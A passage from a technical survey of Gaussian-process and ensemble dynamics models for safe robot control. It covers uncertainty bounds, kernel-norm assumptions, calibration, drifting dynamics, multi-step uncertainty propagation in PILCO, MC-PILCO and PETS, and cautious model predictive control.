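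The guarantee behind the repair is much weaker in practice than one would expect from these numbers. Its multiplier contains the term $2\|y\|/\sigma_n$, which grows as measurements accumulate, and Capone and colleagues found the resulting values too large to use. Their experiments support the shorter lengthscale but don't test the theorem. In a simulated control task with only 10 training points, the controller using the repaired variance kept a one-link robot arm within the desired tracking error, while those using the other two GPs did not.

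### How many standard deviations are enough

Even with a good kernel, we still have to decide how wide the band should be. At a single input, a band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean contains a Gaussian variable about 95% of the time. But a planner searches over thousands of inputs, and a safety argument fails if the true function leaves the band at any input the planner relies on.

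Research on bandits, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, produced a confidence multiplier that works at all inputs at once. An early version came from Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a much tighter one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every input $x$ and every number of observations $t$,

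$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x), \qquad \beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_t + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

The true function $f$ is fixed here, and only the noise is random. This differs from the Bayesian reading of a GP, which treats the function itself as a draw from the prior. The formula has three ingredients besides $\delta$:

- $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of $f$ in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that can be built from the kernel.
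- $R$ limits the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$.
- $\gamma_t$ is the maximum information gain, the most that $t$ noisy observations could reveal about the function. For the squared-exponential kernel it grows only as a power of the logarithm of $t$.

The norm measures how large and how wiggly a function is relative to the kernel. If $f$ is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$, its squared norm is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$, so a single bump of height 2 has norm 2. Steeper changes require a larger norm. With a unit-variance squared-exponential kernel, a function that changes by 1 over half a lengthscale has a norm of at least 2.1, and one that changes by 1 over a tenth of a lengthscale has a norm of at least 10.

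The proof splits the model's error into two parts. Write $\varepsilon$ for the vector of noise values, $f_{1:t}$ for the true function values at the training inputs, and $\lambda$ for the noise variance used in the GP formulas. Then

$$\mu_t(x) - f(x) = k_*^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\varepsilon + \left[k_*^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}f_{1:t} - f(x)\right]$$

The bracket is the error that would remain without measurement noise, and it is at most $B\sigma_t(x)$. The first term is the effect of noise, and it is at most $\sigma_t(x)$ times a measure of the accumulated noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan bound this measure at all times simultaneously, and their bound depends on $R$, the information gain and $\delta$.

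For $B = 2$, $R = 0.1$, an information gain of 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier is

$$\beta = 2 + 0.1\sqrt{2(10 + 1 + 3.0)} \approx 2.5$$

Noise contributes only 0.5 of this. If the true norm is 6, the theorem requires about 6.5 sigmas, so a planner that uses 2.5 has no guarantee. The older formula of Srinivas and colleagues, as Chowdhury and Gopalan restate it, is $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\gamma_{t-1}\ln^3(t/\delta)}$. With the same values of $B$, $\delta$ and the information gain, it gives about 1,150 at round 100.

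A small multiplier doesn't always mean a narrow band. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem sets $\lambda$ slightly above 1, even when the real noise variance is 0.01, and this inflates sigma. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derived less conservative bounds that a computer can evaluate directly. A closely related form, which Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) use in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, is

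$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\det(I + K/\sigma_n^2)}\right)}$$

The newer form of the bound replaces the worst-case information gain with a determinant computed from the actual training inputs. For the single observation at $x = 0$ from the first section, with $B = 2$, $R = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the 2017 theorem multiplies a sigma of 0.71 by 2.3, giving a half-width of 1.6 at that point. The newer form multiplies a sigma of 0.10 by 5.3, giving 0.52. Multipliers from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which sigma they multiply.

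### The norm that nobody knows

All these bounds require $B$, a property of the unknown function. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined what happens when engineers guess it. Bayesian optimisation uses a GP to search for the best setting of something expensive to test, such as a controller on a physical machine. SafeOpt, a popular safe version, tries a setting only if the lower edge of the confidence band for its performance is above a threshold. Its safety guarantee requires a valid multiplier for that band, but published implementations had simply set it to 2, 3 or 4.

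The researchers first generated 100 random functions with norm 10, and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. A band of two sigmas failed to contain the whole function in about 27% of cases on average, with large differences between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function:

| Choice of multiplier | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Theoretical bound with the true norm | 0 |
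| Theoretical bound with the norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |

The theoretical runs used $\delta = 0.01$, which allows about 100 failures. Understating the norm led to 13 times that many, even though the rest of the calculation was rigorous.

Overestimating the norm is safer but can stop learning altogether, because the band becomes so wide that no new setting looks safe. It is also hard to choose a cautious value. Engineers often know how fast a quantity can change, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn realistic knowledge of this kind into a numerical bound on the norm, except in trivial cases. Scampicchio and colleagues also note that a typical function drawn from a GP prior does not belong to the RKHS of the prior's kernel, so no finite $B$ bounds its norm.

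Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, LoSBO, which leaves the GP out of the safety decision. It requires a limit $L$ on the function's slope (a Lipschitz constant) and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After a reading $y$ at one setting, the algorithm treats another setting at distance $d$ as safe if $y - E - Ld$ is at or above the threshold. For a reading of 5, a noise limit of 0.2, a slope limit of 2 and a threshold of 3, every setting within 0.9 of the tested one counts as safe. If both limits are correct, these settings are certain to be safe. The GP still decides which safe setting to try next, so a poor variance slows the search but does not make it unsafe. But the slope limit has to come from physics or a good simulation, since estimating it on the machine would mean testing settings not yet known to be safe.

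Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, also use slopes, but keep the GP in the bound. They assume that the function is a draw from the prior, which removes the norm from the bound. The basic method bounds the error on a finite grid of inputs and uses slope limits to cover the space between grid points. They also constrain the likelihood fit so that the prior agrees with what the engineer knows about slopes, which should help avoid lengthscales that are too long. The weakness is that the safety argument now depends on having the right prior.

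Other researchers try to estimate the norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) points out that the obvious estimate, the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the data, is generally too low when the data are finite, and a low estimate is more dangerous than a high one. The paper's method extrapolates from how the approximation error shrinks as samples accumulate, and requires noise-free samples that are safe to collect. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm during safe optimisation, with statistical guarantees, and test their algorithm on simulators and a real inverted pendulum. This is probably the most practical approach so far, although its guarantees must rest on further assumptions, because a function can always have a narrow spike between the samples.

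In *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) derive a tight uncertainty bound that applies when the noise never exceeds a known size. The bound has the same structure as the usual GP band but holds with certainty instead of high probability. It still assumes that the function lies in the kernel's RKHS.

### What approximations do to the variance

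The computation needed to fit an exact GP grows with the cube of the number of data points, which soon becomes a problem on a real robot. A robot that records 20 transitions per second has 72,000 after an hour, so the kernel matrix has about five billion entries.

Sparse methods summarise the data with a smaller set of auxiliary points, called inducing variables. Other methods keep only a subset of the data or divide the input space among local models. Jagdt and colleagues review these families and find that none had a confidence band valid over the whole input space. For inducing-variable methods, researchers have proved that the approximation converges and have bounded its error at single points, but a controller that searches over all inputs needs a bound that holds for all of them at once.

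Feature methods replace the unknown function with a weighted sum of $M$ fixed functions, such as sines and cosines of different frequencies. Learning means estimating the $M$ weights, and the computation needed for each fit depends mostly on $M$ instead of the number of data points. But enough data from one region can determine all the weights, and sigma can then become small everywhere, because the model cannot represent two functions that agree in that region and differ elsewhere. Sines and cosines on a regular frequency grid also repeat. With a period of 15, sigma at $x = 15$ is exactly as small as at $x = 0$, even if every measurement was near zero.

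Jagdt and colleagues handle these problems by choosing the frequencies from a fixed grid, making the period longer than the region of interest, and adding the approximation error to the band:

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le |f(x) - Pf(x)| + \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

Here $Pf$ is the part of the function that the retained features can represent, and $\beta$ also includes a small correction for what they leave out. For the usual squared-exponential kernel, the paper gives a computable bound on the first term, which shrinks as the model keeps more frequencies.

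In simulations of an inverted pendulum, a controller with this band explored about as well as one with an exact GP, and its computing time hardly depended on the amount of data. The test was easy, because the model had to learn only the error of a linearised pendulum whose assumed mass was off by one gram. The method still needs $B$, which the researchers estimated offline from noise-free samples of the model error. Such samples are easy to get in a simulator but not from a real robot.

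### Ensembles in place of a posterior

Neural ensembles have no posterior variance formula, so the disagreement among the networks has to stand in for it. If network $j$ of $E$ predicts $\mu_j(x)$ and their average is $\bar\mu(x)$, the epistemic variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E}\left(\mu_j(x) - \bar\mu(x)\right)^2$$

The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights. Training makes their predictions similar where there is plenty of data, but the predictions can differ elsewhere. Unlike the posterior variance of a GP with a fixed kernel, the spread of these predictions can depend on the measured values, because a jagged data set may be harder for all the networks to fit in the same way.

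The networks in an ensemble don't necessarily disagree away from the training data. They share an architecture and a training method, so they can all make the same error when they extrapolate. Even if five networks were independent draws from the correct distribution, their standard deviation would typically be off by about a third because there are so few of them. A larger ensemble would reduce this error but not a bias that all its members share.

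The confidence bounds above don't carry over to ensembles. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) take a common approach to this problem. They prove their results for GPs, then use deep ensembles for high-dimensional tasks and tune the weight on uncertainty instead of calculating it. This is reasonable engineering, but the guarantee doesn't cover the ensemble that controls the robot.

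### Testing calibration

Calibration is easy to test in principle. The tester holds back some recorded transitions and divides each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation, which has to include the noise in the recorded outcomes. If the errors are Gaussian, about 68% of the results should fall within ±1 and 95% within ±2. The tester should also compare the average width of the uncertainty bands, since a model can pass this count when large errors in one region are offset by excessive caution in another.

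Measuring the share of points inside the band is a weaker test than the one Fiedler and colleagues used, which counted a failure if the true function left the band at any point. A band can contain 99% of points and still miss part of nearly every function. The stricter test is the relevant one for a safety argument, but it requires knowing the true function, which normally means using a simulator.

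The choice of test data matters even more. Held-out transitions from the old policy test sigma in states the agent already visits, but the planner will use it in states the agent hasn't visited. More points like Schneider's 50 would have been a poor test of the model's uncertainty during a violent swing. Successive steps of one rollout also tend to have similar errors, so 200 steps are much weaker evidence than 200 separate trials.

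Conformal prediction, which Scampicchio and colleagues suggest as an alternative, uses held-out errors to correct the uncertainty estimate as well as test it. A simple version finds the multiplier on the posterior standard deviation that would have covered 95% of those errors and uses it from then on. This requires no kernel norm or particular noise distribution, but it assumes that future cases resemble the held-out ones, which fails when a planner heads for new states.

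Much of the recent evidence on dynamics models is indirect, because researchers measure how well the controller performs. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared a new bound with two older ones in a safe-control task, with a failure probability of 0.001 and up to 1,000 data points. The new bound gave the highest success rate when data were plentiful. Jagdt and colleagues report how much their controller learned and how fast it ran. Such results show that a band is useful for a particular task, but a controller can also succeed with a badly calibrated sigma if the task is forgiving. Capone and colleagues' figures for the robot arm are more direct evidence, and they give strong reason not to take a fitted GP's sigma at face value.

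### When the dynamics change

Even a well-calibrated model becomes overconfident if the machine changes after the agent has collected its data. Motors wear out, batteries run down and loads shift. The variance formula assumes that every measurement comes from the same function, so old data keep the posterior variance low where the model has become wrong.

Suppose an agent has measured the effect of one action 100 times, with a true effect of 1.0 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Then the motor loses half its strength, and the agent takes 10 more measurements. If the noise averages out, the GP's estimates are:

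| Data used | Posterior mean | Sigma | Error, in sigmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 old measurements | 1.00 | 0.010 | 50 |
| 100 old and 10 new | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 48 |
| 10 new only | 0.50 | 0.032 | less than 0.1 |

The new measurements barely move the mean and make sigma even smaller. Discarding the old data more than triples sigma but removes almost all of the error.

Iten and colleagues extend the confidence band to this situation. Let the dynamics in episode $s$ be $f_s$, and let the model use data from episodes $m$ to $n-1$. For each component of the state, with high probability,

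$$|f_n(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) + \xi\sum_{s=m}^{n-1}\|f_{s+1} - f_s\|$$

The second term adds up how much the dynamics have changed since the oldest retained episode, measured in the RKHS norm. The factor $\xi$ grows with the number of retained episodes. No choice of $\beta$ can replace the second term, because $\sigma$ can be close to zero even when the dynamics have changed a lot.

The two algorithms in the paper therefore discard old data. One empties the data buffer at regular intervals, and the other keeps only the most recent episodes. Keeping fewer episodes reduces the drift term but leaves less data for estimating the current dynamics. If the total drift is small enough, the theory suggests a reset interval that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

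In a simulated pendulum task, the researchers gradually halved the maximum force, starting at episode 10. Both forgetting agents recovered. An otherwise similar agent that kept all its data never adapted, and its regret grew linearly. The researchers then tested the resetting version, with an ensemble as its model, on a real radio-controlled car that had to turn and park. At full throttle the best manoeuvre was a drift, but from episode 14 the available throttle fell until only ordinary parking was possible. After 30 episodes the resetting agent could park, but the agent that kept all its data could not.

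Both algorithms forget data on a schedule, whether or not the machine has changed. If the machine is stable, they discard good data. If it changes abruptly just after a reset, the model can stay overconfident until the next reset. Iten and colleagues tuned the interval for their benchmark experiments and leave a method for choosing it from observed data to future work. An agent could watch for prediction errors many times larger than sigma, but it will see them only in states it still visits, and in other states sigma stays as low as it was when the data were new.

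## Carrying uncertainty through a multi-step prediction

The GP formulas in the first section give a mean and a variance at one known input. A 25-step plan has only one known input, the current state together with the first action. From the second step onwards, the input is itself an uncertain prediction, so the planner has to combine that uncertainty with the model's uncertainty about what happens next. Scampicchio and colleagues count this among the three main difficulties of GP-based MPC, along with the computation required for large data sets and guaranteeing that constraints hold in operation.

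An approximation can get the spread of a single step wrong, or it can fail to account for model errors that persist from one step to the next. The standard methods approximate single steps fairly well, but most don't account for persistent errors, which can make long predictions far too confident.

### When the input is a distribution

To keep the formulas short, take a one-dimensional state $x$ and a fixed policy, so that the state determines the action. Suppose the current prediction of the state is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $S$. At any particular $x$, the GP predicts a change $\Delta$ with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The distribution of $\Delta$ averages these predictions over all the places where the system might be:

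$$p(\Delta) = \int \mathcal{N}\left(\Delta \mid \mu(x), \sigma^2(x)\right)\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid m, S)\, dx$$

The Gaussians inside the integral have different centres and widths, so the resulting distribution can be lopsided or have several peaks. It has no closed form, and it feeds into the next step, where the same problem recurs. PILCO replaces this distribution with a Gaussian at every step, and Deisenroth and colleagues compare two ways of choosing that Gaussian. The formulas below leave out process noise, which adds its own variance at each step.

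### Linearising the mean

The cheaper way replaces the curve $\mu(x)$ with its tangent at $m$. A straight line turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian, so the predicted change has

$$\text{mean } \mu(m), \qquad \text{variance } \mu'(m)^2 S + \sigma^2(m)$$

where $\mu'(m)$ is the slope of the posterior mean. Adding the change to the old state, and allowing for the correlation between the two, gives a next state with mean $m + \mu(m)$ and variance $(1 + \mu'(m))^2 S + \sigma^2(m)$.

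Linearisation can be inaccurate because it takes both the slope and sigma from a single point. In the one-observation example from the first section, the GP was conditioned on $y = 1$ at $x = 0$. Suppose the input is now uncertain, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The posterior mean peaks at 0, so its slope there is zero, and sigma is at its lowest because the measurement was taken there. Linearisation predicts a mean of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The exact values are 0.89 and 0.46, so the linearised standard deviation is less than a quarter of the correct one.

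### Moment matching

Moment matching computes the exact mean and variance of $\Delta$ and uses the Gaussian that has them:

$$\text{mean } \mathbb{E}[\mu(x)], \qquad \text{variance } \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(x)] + \mathrm{Var}[\mu(x)]$$

The averages are over the possible values of the uncertain input. The first variance term is the model's average uncertainty over the places where the system might be, and the second measures how much the mean prediction differs between those places. In the example, the terms are 0.19 and 0.02, so nearly all the spread that linearisation missed comes from sigma rising on either side of the measurement.

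With a squared-exponential kernel, these averages are integrals of products of Gaussians, which have exact formulas. PILCO chains them together as follows:

1. It passes the state distribution through the policy, including the limit on the size of the action, and approximates the resulting actions with a Gaussian.
2. It combines state and action into one joint Gaussian, keeping the correlation between them.
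3. It computes the mean and covariance of the predicted change.
4. It adds the change to the state, again keeping the correlation.

Every step in this chain is differentiable, so the optimiser can compute the gradient of the predicted cost from formulas instead of by trial and error. This makes it practical to optimise policies with many parameters, such as the 812-parameter double-pendulum controller described below.

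For $n$ data points, $D$ input dimensions and $E$ predicted dimensions, the computation per step grows as $n^2E^2D$ for moment matching and $n^2ED$ for linearisation. Deisenroth and colleagues report timings in which linearisation was 5 to 10 times faster. The two moments that moment matching computes are exact only if the input is Gaussian, which it usually isn't after the first step.

### The comparison in PILCO

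Deisenroth and colleagues trained PILCO with each method on two simulated tasks, from eight random initialisations. One task was the cart-pole swing-up from the earlier section. The other was to swing up and balance a double pendulum, a two-link arm with a motor at each joint. After every round of learning, they ran the controller 20 times and counted a run as a success if the tip was near its target for the last half second.

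| Task | Moment matching | Linearisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | about 95% | about 83% |
| Double-pendulum swing-up | about 95% | about 80% |

Moment matching reached these levels after 15 to 20 seconds of experience on the cart-pole and about 50 seconds on the double pendulum. Deisenroth and colleagues report that linearisation got stuck in local minima. They attribute this largely to underestimated variances, which often get worse as overconfident predictions feed into later ones. Consistent with this explanation, PILCO never learned the cart-pole task when they removed model uncertainty altogether. Eight initialisations is a small sample, but the gap is similar on both tasks, and the two versions differed only in how they predicted ahead. The experiment measured learning success, not whether the moment-matched variances were correct.

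### Predictions that split in two

Some predictions do not fit any Gaussian well. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) gives the example of a system that follows $\dot{x} = x\cos x$. The system settles at $\pi/2$ (about 1.57) if it starts slightly above zero, and at $-\pi/2$ if it starts slightly below. A small uncertainty about a starting point near zero can therefore lead to two widely separated outcomes.

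If each outcome is equally likely, the Gaussian with the right mean and variance is centred on 0 and has a standard deviation of 1.57. It puts about 25% of the probability within 0.5 of zero, where the system almost never ends up. If there were an obstacle at zero, a planner using this Gaussian would predict a serious risk of collision when the actual risk is close to zero. Linearisation follows only the upper branch when the starting distribution is centred slightly above zero, so its predictions could leave out the risk of hitting an obstacle at −1.57.

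Early in PILCO's learning on the double pendulum, real rollouts under one policy split into separate groups. PILCO then learned a controller that kept the rollouts together, because a Gaussian wide enough to cover separate groups near the target has a high expected cost. Minimising that cost therefore favours policies whose outcomes form a single cluster. This helps when such a policy exists and works well, but *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (Amadio, Dalla Libera et al., 2021) points out that it may not be the best one. If the starting state varies a lot, the best policy might send the system one way from some starts and the other way from others.

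### Sampling trajectories

MC-PILCO represents the prediction with a set of simulated states, called particles, instead of a Gaussian. By default, it draws 400 starting states. For each particle, it computes the action, uses the GP to predict the mean and variance of the next state, and draws one next state from that distribution. It repeats this to the end of the horizon and averages the costs. Unlike a Gaussian, the particles can form two separate groups, and the method works with any kernel.

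With $M$ particles, $T$ steps and $d$ state dimensions, the computation grows as $dMTn^2$, although a graphics processor can run the particles in parallel. Random sampling also adds error. Four hundred particles are plenty for estimating an average cost but too few for estimating the chance of a rare accident. If the true chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 particles crashes.

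Gradients are harder to get from random draws than from formulas. MC-PILCO draws a standard normal number $\epsilon$ and sets the next state to the predicted mean plus $\epsilon$ times the predicted standard deviation. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the next state is a smooth function of the policy's parameters, so it can be differentiated. Earlier researchers had found that gradients computed this way could explode or point in random directions, and concluded that the approach wasn't feasible. Amadio and colleagues made it work by using a less sharply peaked cost function and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the policy during optimisation. MC-PILCO then outperformed PILCO on a simulated cart-pole.

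In the toy car example from the second section, separate GPs for position and velocity predicted a nonzero velocity but no change in position. MC-PILCO also avoids this inconsistency by learning only the change in velocity and calculating the new position from the old and new velocities, assuming constant acceleration over a short step.

### One unknown function, many steps

At every step, MC-PILCO draws a new model error and PILCO adds a new variance, so both treat the model's uncertainty as independent noise. But the unknown function is the same throughout the rollout. A car with slightly misaligned wheels pulls to the left at every step, and these errors don't average out as those from random bumps would.

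The simplest case is an unknown constant drift. Let $x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta$, where $\theta$ has mean zero and standard deviation $s$. After 25 steps the state has moved by $25\theta$, so the true standard deviation is $25s$. If the planner draws a new $\theta$ at each step, the 25 errors are independent, so their variances add to $25s^2$ and the predicted standard deviation is only $5s$.

Real errors usually lie between these extremes. If the errors at any two steps have correlation $\rho$, the variance after $T$ steps is $s^2\left(T + T(T-1)\rho\right)$. The table shows the spread after 25 steps and the chance of ending up beyond a wall $10s$ from the predicted position.

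| Correlation between steps | Standard deviation after 25 steps | Chance of ending beyond the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5s$ | 2% |
| 0.1 | $9.2s$ | 14% |
| 0.5 | $18s$ | 29% |
| 1 | $25s$ | 34% |

A planner that assumes errors at different steps are independent may calculate a safety margin of two standard deviations even when the true risk is one in three. It underestimates the standard deviation less over short horizons. For a constant drift, the underestimate is a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, or about 2.2 after five steps.

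Schneider identified the problem in the 1996 cart-pole paper. The planner treated the outcome of each step as an independent random variable, but Schneider noted that successive errors are highly correlated when the dynamics and the model are smooth and the system moves only a short distance between steps. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in PILCO. They add that moment matching is typically a conservative approximation, which may offset some of the underestimate of uncertainty, but nothing ensures that the two effects cancel.

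Ignoring correlation can also make a prediction too wide. In the one-observation example, the errors at $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$ have a correlation of about −0.72. The measurement constrains the function at $x = 0$ but leaves its slope uncertain, so a mean that is too high on one side is probably too low on the other. Some errors would therefore cancel in a rollout that crosses the measured point. But in a slow system with short time steps, many consecutive states are close together and their errors have the same sign, so ignoring correlation more often makes the prediction too narrow.

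### Same variance, different futures

*On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) shows that the mean and variance at each input aren't enough to predict a trajectory. It compares two GPs with the same mean function and the same variance everywhere, for which the standard methods give identical predictions. The first has a lengthscale of 10, so a sampled function is nearly a constant offset from the mean. The second has a lengthscale of 0.1, so the offset changes almost completely with each small move.

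To show what this hides, they simulated 20,000 trajectories of a simple stand-in for each GP:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is ordinary noise, and $\theta$ is either constant or redrawn at every step. The trajectories spread out far more when $\theta$ was constant. In the long run, a constant $\theta$ shifts the resting point by $\theta/0.05$, so it contributes a standard deviation of $20s$, compared with only about $3.2s$ when $\theta$ is redrawn at every step.

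Hewing and colleagues describe three ways to account for the correlation.

**Conditioning each draw on earlier draws.** The planner draws the first next state from the GP and adds the drawn transition to the GP's data, as if it had been observed. It then draws the next state from the updated GP and repeats the process for each later step. In the drift example, the first draw fixes $\theta$, and all later steps use the same value. This samples from the true distribution of trajectories, with no approximation beyond the finite number of samples. Computation time grows with the cube of the horizon, because each new draw is conditioned on all the earlier ones.

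**Sampling whole functions.** The planner approximates the GP with a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, like the feature methods in the previous section. It draws one set of weights, which gives it an explicit function to use for a whole rollout. Computation then grows only linearly with the horizon. Ten basis functions were enough for the simple examples here, but Hewing and colleagues say that complex applications typically need hundreds to a few thousand. With too few, the sampled functions can all agree far from the data.

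**Linearising with correlations.** This follows the mean path $m_0, m_1, \dots$ as ordinary linearisation does, but keeps the covariance between the model's errors at different steps. Without noise, and from a known start, the variance after $T$ steps is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_T) \approx \sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{j=0}^{T-1} a_i\, a_j\, k_{\text{post}}(m_i, m_j)$$

where $k_{\text{post}}$ is the posterior covariance between the function's values at two points. The factor $a_i$ is the product of the later slopes, which shows how much an error made at step $i$ grows or shrinks by the end. Assuming independence means keeping only the terms with $i = j$. For the constant drift, every term equals $s^2$, so the full sum gives $625s^2$ and the independent version gives $25s^2$. The cost grows with the square of the horizon.

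Linearising with correlations was almost perfect when the unknown quantity was a constant offset, but it made large errors when the unknown quantity was a gain that multiplied the state. In the gain example, model uncertainty is zero at $x = 0$, and the mean trajectory moves towards zero. The method therefore adds less and less uncertainty, even though many possible trajectories are still far from zero, where uncertainty about the gain has a larger effect.

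### Smaller steps can make it worse

We would normally expect a simulation with smaller time steps to be more accurate. Ridderbusch and colleagues show that the independence assumption reverses this for the variance. Their example is $\dot{x} = -ax + B$, where $a$ is known and $B$ is an unknown constant with variance $\beta$. The system settles at $B/a$, so the true long-run variance is $\beta/a^2$. Simulating it with steps of length $h$, and assuming that the state is independent of the model, gives

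$$\frac{\beta}{a^2}\cdot\frac{ah}{2-ah}$$

With $a = 1$, the predicted standard deviation is 23% of the true one for a step of 0.1 and 7% for a step of 0.01. Each step in effect draws a new, independent $B$, so a smaller step averages over more draws.

Ridderbusch and colleagues attribute the error to a covariance missing from the widely used formulas for feeding a GP's predictions back into itself. The starting state may be independent of the model, but every later predicted state depends on the function that produced it. The effect may be milder in practice than in the example, because a smaller step often comes with more frequent measurements, and the extra data reduce the model's uncertainty.

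Their correction, called PULL, replaces the GP with a series of straight-line models along the mean path and tracks how the state covaries with the model. They tested it on $\dot{x} = x\cos x$, using a GP fitted to nine data points. For comparison, they sampled 5,000 functions from the GP and ran each from 150 starting points. PULL slightly underestimated the sampled spread, while the older formulas were far off. It couldn't reproduce the split around zero, because each straight-line model still produces a single Gaussian. So far it works only for one-dimensional systems, because with more dimensions it would have to track correlations between the components of the state.

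### The same choice in neural ensembles

A neural ensemble makes it easy to sample functions, since each trained network is a complete function. PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, plans by sending particles through an ensemble of probabilistic networks. One version assigns each particle to one network for the whole trajectory. Another picks a network at random for each particle at every step.

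If the networks disagree about a constant drift with standard deviation $s$, using one network for each whole trajectory gives a spread of $25s$ after 25 steps, while switching networks at every step gives $5s$. Switching also produces trajectories that no single network would predict, as if a car's wheels changed alignment several times a second. Using a fixed network also keeps epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separate over the whole trajectory, because only differences between the networks' average trajectories come from lack of data. The environment's noise should still be redrawn at every step if it is independent over time.

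The main limitation is the small number of functions, since five networks can represent at most five values of the drift, however many particles pass through them. Neural networks can also need more data than GPs. Amadio and colleagues note that they did in the PETS experiments on low-dimensional systems such as the cart-pole.

### Sampled functions inside MPC

*Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (2024) brings whole-function sampling into MPC. Its solver improves a plan over several iterations and needs the value and slope of each sampled function along the current plan. The method draws these jointly from the GP, conditioning on the values it has already drawn. It can therefore plan with a finite set of sampled functions without constructing any of them in full.

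That method gave no guarantee about how many functions are enough. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, supply one. Their controller looks for a single action sequence that satisfies the constraints under every sampled function, with an extra margin for noise and for the gap between samples. After each real step, it discards functions that the observed motion has ruled out. The argument requires at least one sampled function to be within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the true one everywhere. If a single draw achieves this with probability at least $p$, the number of draws needed for an overall failure probability of $\delta$ is

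$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 0.001$, $N$ is about 70 draws if $p$ is 0.1, and about 7.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The probability $p$ falls quickly as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and it also falls when the true function may lie far from the posterior mean. Calculating $p$ requires the bound on the RKHS norm, which is hard to obtain, as the previous section explained. Prajapat and colleagues estimated part of $p$ by sampling, so in practice $N$ is also an estimate.

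In a test on a simulated car making an evasive lane change over 51 steps of 60 milliseconds, the predictions used 200, 20,000 and 20 million sampled functions. More samples gave a tighter bound on where the car could go. An older method, which takes the worst case separately at each step, gave a region that was already extremely large after 14 steps. Its worst case can come from a different function at each step, even though the function actually stays the same. Ignoring this can make a planner far too cautious, as well as too confident.

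The full controller ran on a simulated pendulum with 36 training points. Seventy sampled functions were enough for a safety probability of at least 99.9%, and the controller brought the pendulum upright without breaking its limits. The controller needed one solver iteration per 15-millisecond time step, but each iteration took about 105 milliseconds, even with an RTX 4090 graphics card drawing the samples in parallel. It would have to run about seven times faster to control a real pendulum at that rate.

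## Planning with constraints that widen with uncertainty

A planner that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every future step can use the standard deviation in its objective, in its constraints, or in both. A larger standard deviation worsens a plan's score when it is used in the objective, but can rule the plan out when it is used in a constraint. If the constraints rule out every plan, the planner has none to return, just when the machine may be close to danger. Most of the work described here aims to keep at least one safe plan available.

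### Variance in the objective

Suppose the output $y$ of a system should follow a reference $y_d$. Murray-Smith, Sbarbaro and colleagues (2003), in *Adaptive, Cautious, Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Priors*, minimise the expected squared error. As before, the variance simply adds to the squared error of the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y_d - y)^2\right] = (y_d - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Both terms depend on the action $u$. At the best action, the derivative of the sum is zero, so

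$$2(y_d - \mu)\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial \sigma^2}{\partial u}$$

If the variance doesn't depend on the action, the right-hand side is zero and the controller sets the predicted mean equal to the reference. If a stronger action would make the outcome less certain, the controller keeps the mean short of the reference. The controller for the linear system with an uncertain gain was cautious in the same way, but with a GP the amount of caution depends on how much data there is near the current state. Designers of adaptive controllers usually have to tune a penalty on control effort by hand. Murray-Smith and colleagues argue that the variance term makes this penalty unnecessary in many applications.

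They simulated a nonlinear system with a controller that started with five data points and refitted its GP after every step. A second controller, which left the variance out of the cost, had larger tracking errors and was less robust. The paper reports no error figures, and the result comes from one simulated system, but only the cost function differed between the two controllers. Planning further ahead made the controller more cautious, with smoother actions but worse immediate tracking.

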